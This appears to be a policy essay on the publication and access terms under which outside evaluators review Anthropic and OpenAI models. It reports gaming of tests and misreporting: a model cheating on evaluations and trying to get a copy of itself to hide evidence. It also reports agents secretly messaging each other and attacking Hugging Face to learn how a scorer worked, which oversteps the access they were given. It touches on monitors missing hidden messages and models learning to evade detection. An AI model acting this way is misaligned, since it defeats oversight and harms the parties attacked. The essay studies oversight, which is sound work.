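Approval rights continued elsewhere after they ended for the Frontier Risk Report. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, it stated at the top that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. METR said it had not changed any conclusions or softened any wording because of this review. As with Anthropic's pilot report, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking only for confidential information.

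METR also told readers that the contract let it freely publish anything based only on information that was by then public, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on nonpublic information. METR warned that the public should therefore not rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The report shows why this right could matter. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, but the model cheated on the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. For example, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

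METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which outsiders can examine, and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it. OpenAI could also have stopped METR from publishing a conclusion that depended on nonpublic information. Nothing suggests that OpenAI abused this position. The published report describes the cheating in detail and mentions incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. But readers could give the reassuring conclusion its proper weight only because METR said where the evidence came from and who had approved the text.

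### What written standards require

METR and the developers agreed on the publication terms for each of these reports. Several organisations have also written standards for outside evaluations, but these deal more with how evaluators test models and describe their methods than with what a developer may remove from a report.

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). METR staff contributed to the standard. In every model assessment, SecureBio follows principles that expand on AEF-1. Disclosures about independence and access help readers even when the evidence is secret. For example, readers who know how little time SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra can judge how much weight a reassuring result would deserve, even if they can't see the test data.

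In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued *Best Practice*, its guidance for outside evaluators. The network's members are ten governments and public bodies, including those of the UK, the United States and the European Union. *Best Practice* covers only automated tests of AI models, which a computer grades without a person judging each answer. The network asks evaluators to keep full records of each test, state how uncertain their results are, and document whether the model's safeguards were switched on. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results or set rules on a developer's right to approve a report.

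However, one practice the network recommends, preregistration, could help with confidential evidence. Evaluators draw up and approve their planned experiments, and even a draft report, before they start work on the model. If an evaluator also published the list of planned tests, readers could compare it with the final report and notice when a result was missing. The evaluator would not have to reveal the result or explain why it was absent. If the model was unannounced, publishing the list in advance would reveal that it existed, but the evaluator could deposit the list privately and publish it with the report.

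The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default. At a minimum, they should explain the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limitations of the results, and any conflicts of interest, including their relationship with the developer. By this standard, METR was correct to disclose OpenAI's approval right, although the paper does not specifically mention such rights.

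The institute also says evaluators should consider withholding dangerous information in test questions, methods of bypassing a model's safeguards, and questions that could end up in the training data of later models. All three concern misuse or the validity of future tests. The list does not include a developer's commercial secrets, which accounted for most of the redactions in the Opus 4.6 report. METR's four criteria would be more useful to an evaluator deciding whether to accept such a redaction.

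The institute recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. An evaluator could use this approach to have a government institute check confidential evidence that it can't show the public. Readers would still have to trust others' judgment of the evidence, but no longer only the evaluator's and the developer's. However, the AI Security Institute reported from a discussion of evaluation practice that what evaluators should share "remains an open question".

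The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body through which developers have described their practices, presents outside assessments as a complement to developers' own. It suggests that, in appropriate contexts, outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, make the methods more independent and add expertise. This role is more modest than the one METR has in mind when it calls for periodic assessments throughout the industry. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI sent METR a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding software.

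These documents mainly concern evaluations and the reports on them, but the Canadian paper also covers presentations and "other communication channels". In all of these, it tells evaluators to leave out anything that could help people misuse a model. Neither it nor the network's guidance has a rule like METR's on what staff may say about a developer. If a METR researcher gave a conference talk about the Opus 4.6 review, the Canadian paper would advise her not to explain how to get round the model's safeguards. If someone asked her whether Anthropic was more careful than its competitors, she would have only METR's policy to guide her.

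## Publication terms for evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR negotiated terms separately for each of its earlier reports, mostly for work on a model or document that a developer had chosen to share. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work among their staff for weeks or months, but both companies wanted some control over what the evaluators could publish.

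### The September pledges and the open letter

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a September essay that evaluators should be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them, Reuters reported. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access".

For OpenAI this was a large change, at least formally. In its answers to a 2025 questionnaire, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it reported outside testers' findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant", whereas an evaluator with editorial independence would write her own report.

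However, neither company's phrase establishes who controls the evidence. An evaluator could control the wording of her report and still lose the facts supporting its main conclusion if the developer may remove whatever it considers confidential. OpenAI said in September that assessors should control their findings and that developers should be able to protect sensitive information, but these principles conflict whenever a finding depends on such information.

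Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions that month in an open letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the developers and protection from retaliation. Only the first is directly about publication, but the others affect what evaluators publish. An evaluator with narrow access has less to report, and one who fears losing access may leave out a criticism that her contract allows.

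The evaluators also argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer it assesses, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, seems to fail this condition because it and Anthropic announced a joint business group in December 2025. Anthropic will pay directly for the evaluation, which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead.

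A firm that wants to keep a large commercial partner has a reason to criticize it gently, even if no contract requires this. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. Nobody has accused Faculty of anything similar. Its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

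### What the companies asked for in October

In mid-October, before either company had announced detailed terms, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two sources, who were familiar with the talks and did not want to be named, said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

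The companies were worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to a competitor. One proposal was for the developer's employees to observe the evaluators at work. A second would have stopped an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at a competitor at the same time. An observer might prevent leaks, but staff would probably say less to an evaluator if a colleague was listening. The second proposal would be awkward for a small organisation such as METR, which had agreements with both companies by the end of November.

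Another person, who knew about earlier dealings with the AI developers, told Reuters that information the developers consider crucial intellectual property can also help outsiders judge a model's risk. Anthropic withheld one such piece of information, a computing estimate, from its pilot sabotage report.

Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether there had been major redactions.

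Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI's denial covered only the full text, and a developer can change what readers learn by removing a few sentences. But Reuters was describing negotiating positions, and companies often ask for more than they expect to get. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, which is a normal term in most industries.

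On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with their staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, which Reuters described on 15 October. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic may require redactions, which they can challenge in public. Those in the third also get access similar to an employee's, and their publication rights are similar to those in the second tier.

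An evaluator therefore gains most of its freedom to publish when it moves from the first tier to the second. SecureBio, which is in the first tier, published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now examining the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. Anthropic has said it may give SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review.

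This arrangement gives Anthropic time to find out whether a new evaluator is competent and can keep secrets. It also gives the evaluator a reason to please Anthropic, which will read its work before deciding whether to promote it. A first-tier review may still be frank, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic approved it because it was fair or because it was mild. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing its promotion criteria in advance and deciding on promotions before it sees an evaluator's conclusions.

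According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic requires evaluators to be competent and independent, so they should not, for example, hold its shares or receive its funding. Anthropic's direct payments for Faculty's work are hard to reconcile with the funding condition. Anthropic has acknowledged that the industry has no settled standards for evaluators' funding, access or reporting.

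### What METR may publish about Anthropic

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far. Six of its employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks (the danger that a model will pursue goals its developer did not intend), according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

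Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. UA.News lists these as customer data, information protected by attorney-client privilege, and details of model architecture (a model's internal design). Reuters reports that METR's staff are not allowed to see any of the three. If both accounts are right, most redactions would remove information that METR's staff had seen by accident or inferred from material they were allowed to see.

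The three categories may not be a complete list of what Anthropic can redact. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says that redactions cover "areas such as" these three. In 2025, Anthropic's redactions mainly concerned its training methods, the differences between its models and the progress of its internal research. None of the three categories clearly covers all of that, so METR could publish much more under the new terms if the list is complete.

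When METR summarised its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. Under the October terms, Anthropic can require a redaction only if the information is in one of the agreed categories.

METR may also describe a redaction publicly and say whether it considers the redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the missing information. For example, METR might find that one of Anthropic's monitoring tools often misses messages that AI agents hide from their users, and that an unusual feature of the model's architecture is the cause. Anthropic might allow METR to publish the failure but remove the sentence naming the feature. METR could then write that Anthropic removed one sentence about model architecture, that the sentence explained why the tool fails, and that the redaction was unjustified because competitors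 would have learned little from the sentence.

METR could not add that the feature also appears in a rival's published model, because an expert might then identify the feature. Even the permitted objection reveals to competitors that the monitoring problem has an architectural cause. METR would have to decide whether the objection was important enough to justify revealing this, or whether to say only that it disagreed with one redaction. Anthropic could still insist on removing the sentence, because the reported terms do not mention an outside arbitrator, so the main effect of the right to object is to make an unreasonable redaction embarrassing.

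Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison fits the evaluators' access, although a bank cannot choose its regulator or ask it to leave. It fits publication less well, because US bank inspectors' reports are normally confidential, whereas part of METR's job is to inform the public.

METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report soon after the announcement, according to METR's list of updates. The review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings appeared on 20 October, and the review of the section on automated research appeared on 5 November. METR had presumably done most of the work on the first review before 15 October, so that review provides little evidence of how the new terms work in practice.

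The October terms, as the companies and the press have described them, concern METR's published assessments. METR's comment rule still applies if an interviewer asks one of the six employees whether Anthropic is a careful company. After months in Anthropic's offices, she will find the rule harder to follow than her colleagues do.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research and METR had tested its models before. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI said that assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the evaluation. These include model checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training), source code, training data, monitoring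 systems and discussions with staff.

All four can publish their findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio. Their other terms differ a good deal.

Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to secretly work against their developer; that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour; that models have not attempted it during internal use; and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the other three. Each will include the methods, conclusions, limitations and any questions Apollo couldn't assess.

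OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. METR has a similar right to object at Anthropic. The main difference is that METR's agreement defines the categories of information the developer can remove, while "confidential information" could cover nearly everything an outsider sees inside OpenAI.

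METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.) METR will set its own priorities and can examine copies of the model saved during training, records of the model's attempts, and alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this review is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in principle on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but as of November they had not settled its scope.

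Transluce will spend six weeks examining the tests OpenAI uses to check models for behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will work at OpenAI's offices and give independent insights to both the company and the public. However, according to Mowshowitz, Transluce cannot share results about internal-only models with the public.

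This restriction is serious because it could mislead readers. Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests catch nearly all lies by a released model but only half of the lies by a new internal one. Transluce could publish the first result but would have to leave out the second, at least until OpenAI released the new model. Readers would then overestimate the tests unless Transluce warned them that its published results covered only released models. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and information on how test results affect release decisions.

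Goodfire will analyse models' internals to monitor training and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. Its primary audience is OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish findings as the work progresses. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. The refusal may suggest that Goodfire is independent, but an organisation that mainly helps a developer fix its models has a different job from one that reports on the developer to the public.

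### How Apollo can use what employees say

Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI told NPR that it has a process for giving assessors statements about things they learned informally, so the other three assessors may have access to a similar process.

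Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions to Apollo's team over lunch that a monitoring tool was off for two weeks in August for one group of internal agents. The absence of alerts from those agents in that period would then not support Apollo's claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo writes down the engineer's statement and asks OpenAI to attest to it.

If OpenAI attests that the tool was off, Apollo can report this and adjust its conclusion. OpenAI might still ask Apollo to remove details, such as what the agents were working on, or offer to confirm only something vaguer, such as that monitoring was "incomplete during part of the summer". Apollo could publish the vaguer statement, but readers would not know whether the gap lasted an hour or a month. Apollo would do better to say that OpenAI confirmed only part of what Apollo had asked it to confirm.

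Apollo may not need the attestation. Its access includes monitoring systems and flagged behaviours, so if the August records show no activity from the tool for fourteen days, Apollo has found the gap itself. It knew where to look because of the engineer's remark, but the rule as Apollo describes it seems to depend on whether Apollo can support the finding, not on what prompted the search. In this respect, the rule resembles the looser reading of METR's comment rule. OpenAI could still ask for redactions of the records.

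The engineer could also be wrong. OpenAI might show Apollo that it had replaced the tool in August with a newer one, whose alerts went to a different database. Apollo would then drop the point, and the rule would have prevented a false accusation. Lunchtime remarks are poor evidence. Official answers can be wrong too, and Anthropic had to correct the first account it gave METR of how it had trained its models. But an attestation at least makes someone at the company responsible for checking the answer.

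In the hardest case, OpenAI declines to attest and the records are unclear. Apollo could not publish the engineer's claim, but it could write that it was unable to conclude that models had behaved well throughout August because OpenAI had declined an attestation relevant to monitoring during internal use. The prospect of this criticism would give OpenAI a reason to confirm the claim.

How much readers can learn from a refusal depends on why OpenAI refuses. Suppose that 80% of the statements Apollo submits are true, and that OpenAI declines to attest to all of the false ones and to 30% of the true ones. The share of refusals that concern true statements would be:

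(0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 1) = 0.24 / 0.44 ≈ 55%

A reader who knew only that OpenAI had refused could not tell whether the statement was true. But if OpenAI always showed Apollo why a false statement was wrong, and Apollo then removed it, every refusal left in the report would concern a true statement. Apollo would help readers by saying whether OpenAI had disputed a statement or only declined to confirm it. OpenAI might object that the second description would effectively admit the statement was true.

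When OpenAI declines an attestation, Apollo also has to name the attestation's subject without stating the alleged fact, as in the wording above. Readers would learn almost nothing from "OpenAI declined one attestation," but "OpenAI declined to confirm that its monitoring tool was off for two weeks in August" would publish the claim that OpenAI had refused to confirm.

Asking for an attestation can also expose the employee. If only four engineers knew about the tool, OpenAI could work out from the request that one of them had talked. Apollo could ask for attestations on many routine questions, including some it could already answer, so that no single request stood out. The engineer would also have to be on OpenAI's list of approved contacts, because Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches it. An engineer with an embarrassing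 story might well decide not to tell it, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

### The agreements compared

The table compares each evaluator's terms. For METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, the entries on approval, redaction and objection come mainly from OpenAI's general statements to Reuters and NPR, which are less detailed than Apollo's account of its own agreement.

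| Agreement | Access | Approval before publication | Redaction | Right to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | Part of the approval | None in Reuters' account |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | Not needed | Anthropic may require redactions | May challenge redactions publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Not needed | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | May describe redactions and dispute them publicly |
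| OpenAI and Apollo | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff, for four months | Attestation or independent proof for information from staff | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | May explain the effect of redactions and report a refused attestation |
| OpenAI and METR | One large training run | OpenAI says it seeks none over the full text | Confidential information | May disclose major redactions |
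| OpenAI and Transluce | Selected models, alignment tests and researchers, for six weeks | OpenAI says it seeks none over the full text | Confidential information; no public results on internal-only models | May disclose major redactions |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Internals of models and training runs | OpenAI says it seeks none over the full text | Confidential information | May disclose major redactions |

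METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. In the same autumn, it received employee-like access at Anthropic and access to a single training run at OpenAI. Since the evaluator was the same, METR's reputation or competence can't explain the difference.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics of OpenAI's programme have focused on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed to be able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought interviews were important because employees can point out what outsiders are missing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had given this as a purpose of outside assessments a year earlier, stating that they "protect against blind spots".

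The three dismissed researchers also considered the terms inadequate. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators, wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors have access like an employee's, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He had asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access. Their dismissal by OpenAI may have influenced the three researchers' view, but the published terms support much of what they say.

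Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which employees the team speaks to. According to Apollo's announcement, OpenAI may also withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Mowshowitz pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He still welcomed the programme as a set of valuable investigations by credible partners, which OpenAI had undertaken voluntarily.

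OpenAI explained its terms by saying that there were no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, added that the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also said it had developed its procedures with the assessors' advice, to balance access against security and confidentiality. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

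These are reasonable grounds for starting with a limited pilot, but the pilot still isn't employee-like access, because employees can normally talk to colleagues without telling management first. Standards were also as lacking in September, when Altman made the promise, as they were in November. Anthropic faced the same lack of standards and has similar secrets to protect, yet it gave METR much wider access a month earlier.

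OpenAI has done better in promising editorial independence. Apollo controls its conclusions, can publish unfavourable ones, and can tell readers when OpenAI has withheld a confirmation. But OpenAI's control over the evidence limits the value of that independence. Apollo can write freely only about the facts OpenAI lets it establish and publish, and Transluce has to leave out unreleased models, which the public knows least about.

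### The White House accord and the law

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September, has no rules on what evaluators may say. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the one-page text does not specify how reviews should be done, according to Reuters. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that Trump encouraged companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. This claim is plausible because a company could satisfy such a general commitment with almost any outside review, including one that needed its approval.

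The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the European Union's AI Act, sets out when developers need an independent assessment, as Koivula and Tlaie noted. It also calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues found that it does not specify what this means in practice. These provisions help determine what an evaluator learns about a developer, but whether she may publish it still depends on her contract.

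California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, regulates what developers publish. A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must state in its report on a new model to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets from these documents, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can without revealing the secrets. Apollo and METR negotiated similar terms for their own reports, which the law does not cover.

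The California law also protects certain employees of a developer who report a serious danger to the authorities, and the developer cannot use a contract to stop them. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The six METR researchers at Anthropic do much the same work, but METR employs them, so the law probably doesn't protect them.

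## Whether the rules build trust or weaken criticism

A METR researcher who follows the comment rule keeps some opinions to herself that the public would probably like to hear, since she has seen the evidence. The rule is worth this cost if it helps METR learn things that it can publish later. The argument that it does goes like this:

- Developers share secrets with outsiders only if they expect the outsiders to keep them.
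- Evaluators are less likely to leak if their staff comment only on public evidence.
- Staff who keep to public evidence can still criticize developers.
- The public therefore learns more than it would if evaluators spoke freely.

METR has not made the argument in this form, but it has defended parts of it. In a note to its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders who won't pass them on. It also thought it very reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental disclosures.

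### Secrecy, leaks and room for criticism

Developers care a great deal about secrecy. Before METR looked into the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, wanted to make sure outside groups couldn't view the company's intellectual property, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Anthropic withheld its model architectures from METR because it thought this information was especially likely to leak.

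A developer may trust an evaluator to keep secrets and still refuse access, because it doesn't want to spend its engineers' time or fears what the evaluator would find. It can also protect itself by suing over a broken confidentiality agreement, redacting the report, or withholding its most valuable secrets. An evaluator that has accepted these protections may gain little extra trust by also being careful about what it says on podcasts.

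The claim about leaks is plausible. METR (2026) says its confidentiality measures mainly address leaks in conversation and through its computer systems. In an interview, a researcher will probably make fewer mistakes if she only has to check whether she can cite a public source than if she has to judge on the spot whether a confidential detail is harmless. However, a rule about public comments does not cover private messages, which were the focus of a leak investigation at OpenAI in autumn 2026.

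The rule also leaves room for criticism. For example, anyone at METR can repeat its published findings about GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. But when staff discuss METR's own work with developers, they can repeat only what METR has published, and developers have some influence over what it publishes. If the reports become milder, the remarks based on them will too, even if the comment rule stays the same.

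The public learns more from external evaluations only if evaluators publish enough of what they see, and a developer can refuse to work with evaluators who publish too much.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer gains 10 from an outside review, because customers trust it more and it can fix the flaws the evaluator finds, but loses 100 if the evaluator leaks its secrets. If the chance of a leak is *p*, the review is worth 10 − 100*p* to the developer on average, so it grants access only if *p* is below 10%. So far, the example supports restraint, because an evaluator that reduces its chance of a leak from 12% to 5% gains access it would have been refused.

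The developer also loses something if the evaluator publishes an unfavourable finding. Let this cost 20, and let *q* be the chance that it happens. The developer now grants access only if:

10 − 100*p* − 20*q* > 0

If the chance of a leak is 5%, the developer would accept an evaluator only if it thought the chance of the evaluator publishing something unfavourable, *q*, was below 25%. It would refuse an evaluator with a *q* of 30%, even if the unfavourable finding was accurate.

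Suppose there is a 40% chance that the developer has a serious safety problem. An outside tester who uses only the public model would find such a problem 30% of the time and would always publish it, so the public would hear of a problem in 0.40 × 0.30 = 12% of cases. An evaluator with access would find it 90% of the time, so if she published everything, the public would hear of a problem in 36% of cases. But the developer won't give access to anyone for whom that figure is above 25%, so she has to hold back almost a third of the serious problems she finds. The public would still hear of a problem about twice as often from her as from the outside tester.

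The result changes with the chance of a leak and the cost of bad news:

| Chance of a leak | Cost to the developer of an unfavourable finding | Highest chance of publication it accepts | Compared with outside testing (12%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 20 | 10% | Public learns less |
| 5% | 20 | 25% | Public learns more |
| 2% | 20 | 40% | Public learns more, and the evaluator can publish everything |
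| 5% | 50 | 10% | Public learns less |
| 0% | 50 | 20% | Public learns more |
| 0% | 100 | 10% | Public learns less |

When an unfavourable finding means a loss of 20 for the developer, an evaluator who is better at keeping secrets can criticise more. One with an 8% chance of leaking has to be so lenient that the public would be better off with outside tests, while one with a 2% chance can publish every problem she finds. This is a stronger defence of METR's rule than saying only that the rule doesn't restrict criticism.

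The defence fails if the developer dislikes criticism as much as it dislikes leaks. When each counts as a loss of 100 to the developer, even an evaluator that never leaks can gain access only by withholding most of its findings. A comment rule lowers the chance of a leak, but a developer may also punish accurate criticism that reveals no secrets. Once an evaluator keeps secrets well enough, it can offer such a developer nothing more except a milder report.

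The example leaves out two points in favor of access. A developer may fix a problem that the evaluator reports only in private, which helps the public even though the public never hears of it. Other people can also keep testing the public model while the evaluator works inside the company, so the public is worse informed only if the review replaces those tests. That could happen if the same few experts would otherwise have run them, or if journalists and officials read a mild report and stop looking.

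The developer's gain from a review isn't fixed either. If its competitors admit evaluators and it would lose 20 in reputation by refusing, a review is worth 30 more to it than a refusal, before counting leaks and unfavourable findings. With a 5% chance of a leak and a loss of 50 from an unfavourable finding, it would accept any *q* up to 50%, and the evaluator could publish everything. Pressure on the developer can therefore secure the access that restraint is meant to secure, without the evaluator giving up any criticism.

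### What METR says it held back

METR has been fairly open about holding back. It wrote in its Frontier Risk Report, which covered four developers, that its reliance on strong working relationships with companies influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions such as how hard to argue over a redaction. The design let companies leave without anyone being told, and METR set itself a "relatively high bar" for objecting.

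METR also left out some unflattering claims that it said were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. A good editor would cut such claims about any company, but METR did not say whether it was as strict with equally weak claims that flattered the companies. If it wasn't, the report would be tilted in their favour even if every sentence in it was true.

I think readers lose the most from the third practice METR admitted to, which was trying not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

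A government deciding which company to inspect first would want such a comparison, and so would a business choosing a supplier. METR's comment rule lets staff compare two developers' models, but staff have less to cite if official reports avoid comparisons. But a company that expected to come last could have withdrawn silently, and the public might have learned less from a comparison of two willing companies than from a joint report on four.

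METR stood by its claims and conclusions "even in light of these considerations". Readers can't verify this, but they know METR held back only because it disclosed this in the summary. An evaluator that held back just as much without disclosing it would look more independent.

In its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR encouraged openness in a way that withheld less from readers. It published the model's bad behaviour, including attempts to conceal it, and credited OpenAI with detecting and sharing the incidents. METR reasoned that a company able to catch these fairly obvious problems would probably also catch more worrying ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It added that it might become more concerned if later models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

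A developer that shares bad news can benefit from this treatment, and the public still gets the news. But the reasoning is generous to OpenAI because it assumes monitoring that catches clumsy misbehaviour would also catch careful misbehaviour. METR acknowledged that nobody could confirm this without deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into software through a specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigate, along with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They published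 METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. This was reasonable, because 30–40% of the test's targets could not be broken into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. But the answer also shifts some attention from OpenAI's models to the test.

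The agreement left out three subjects that METR had earlier proposed for such investigations: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. In a summary with the same title on Redwood's website, Greenblatt (2026) listed other exclusions, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and corrective plans. The report could therefore cover what the agents did in great detail, but not whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

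OpenAI also chose the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It had said in a public talk that agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and had continued to compromise the company's systems after 13 July. The researchers cited the talk, so readers at least know that the period did not cover all of this activity.

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The original plan was for two days, from 29 to 31 July. In that time they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they asked how OpenAI had chosen these transcripts, OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clarify this and run more experiments. After their second draft noted gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them again on 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

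The extra visits greatly improved the report. The researchers traced 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them and estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Until the third visit, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the cheating. OpenAI offered these visits beyond the original plan, so they are some of the best evidence that a good working relationship can help the public learn more.

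The researchers also couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own staff too. The researchers spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them around $400,000 worth of free model use and raised their usage limit tenfold so they could get through the transcripts. Even so, they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other roughly 5% of the agents. They found no case of it lying in its analysis but couldn't rule that out.

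### Redactions, edits and the authors' defence

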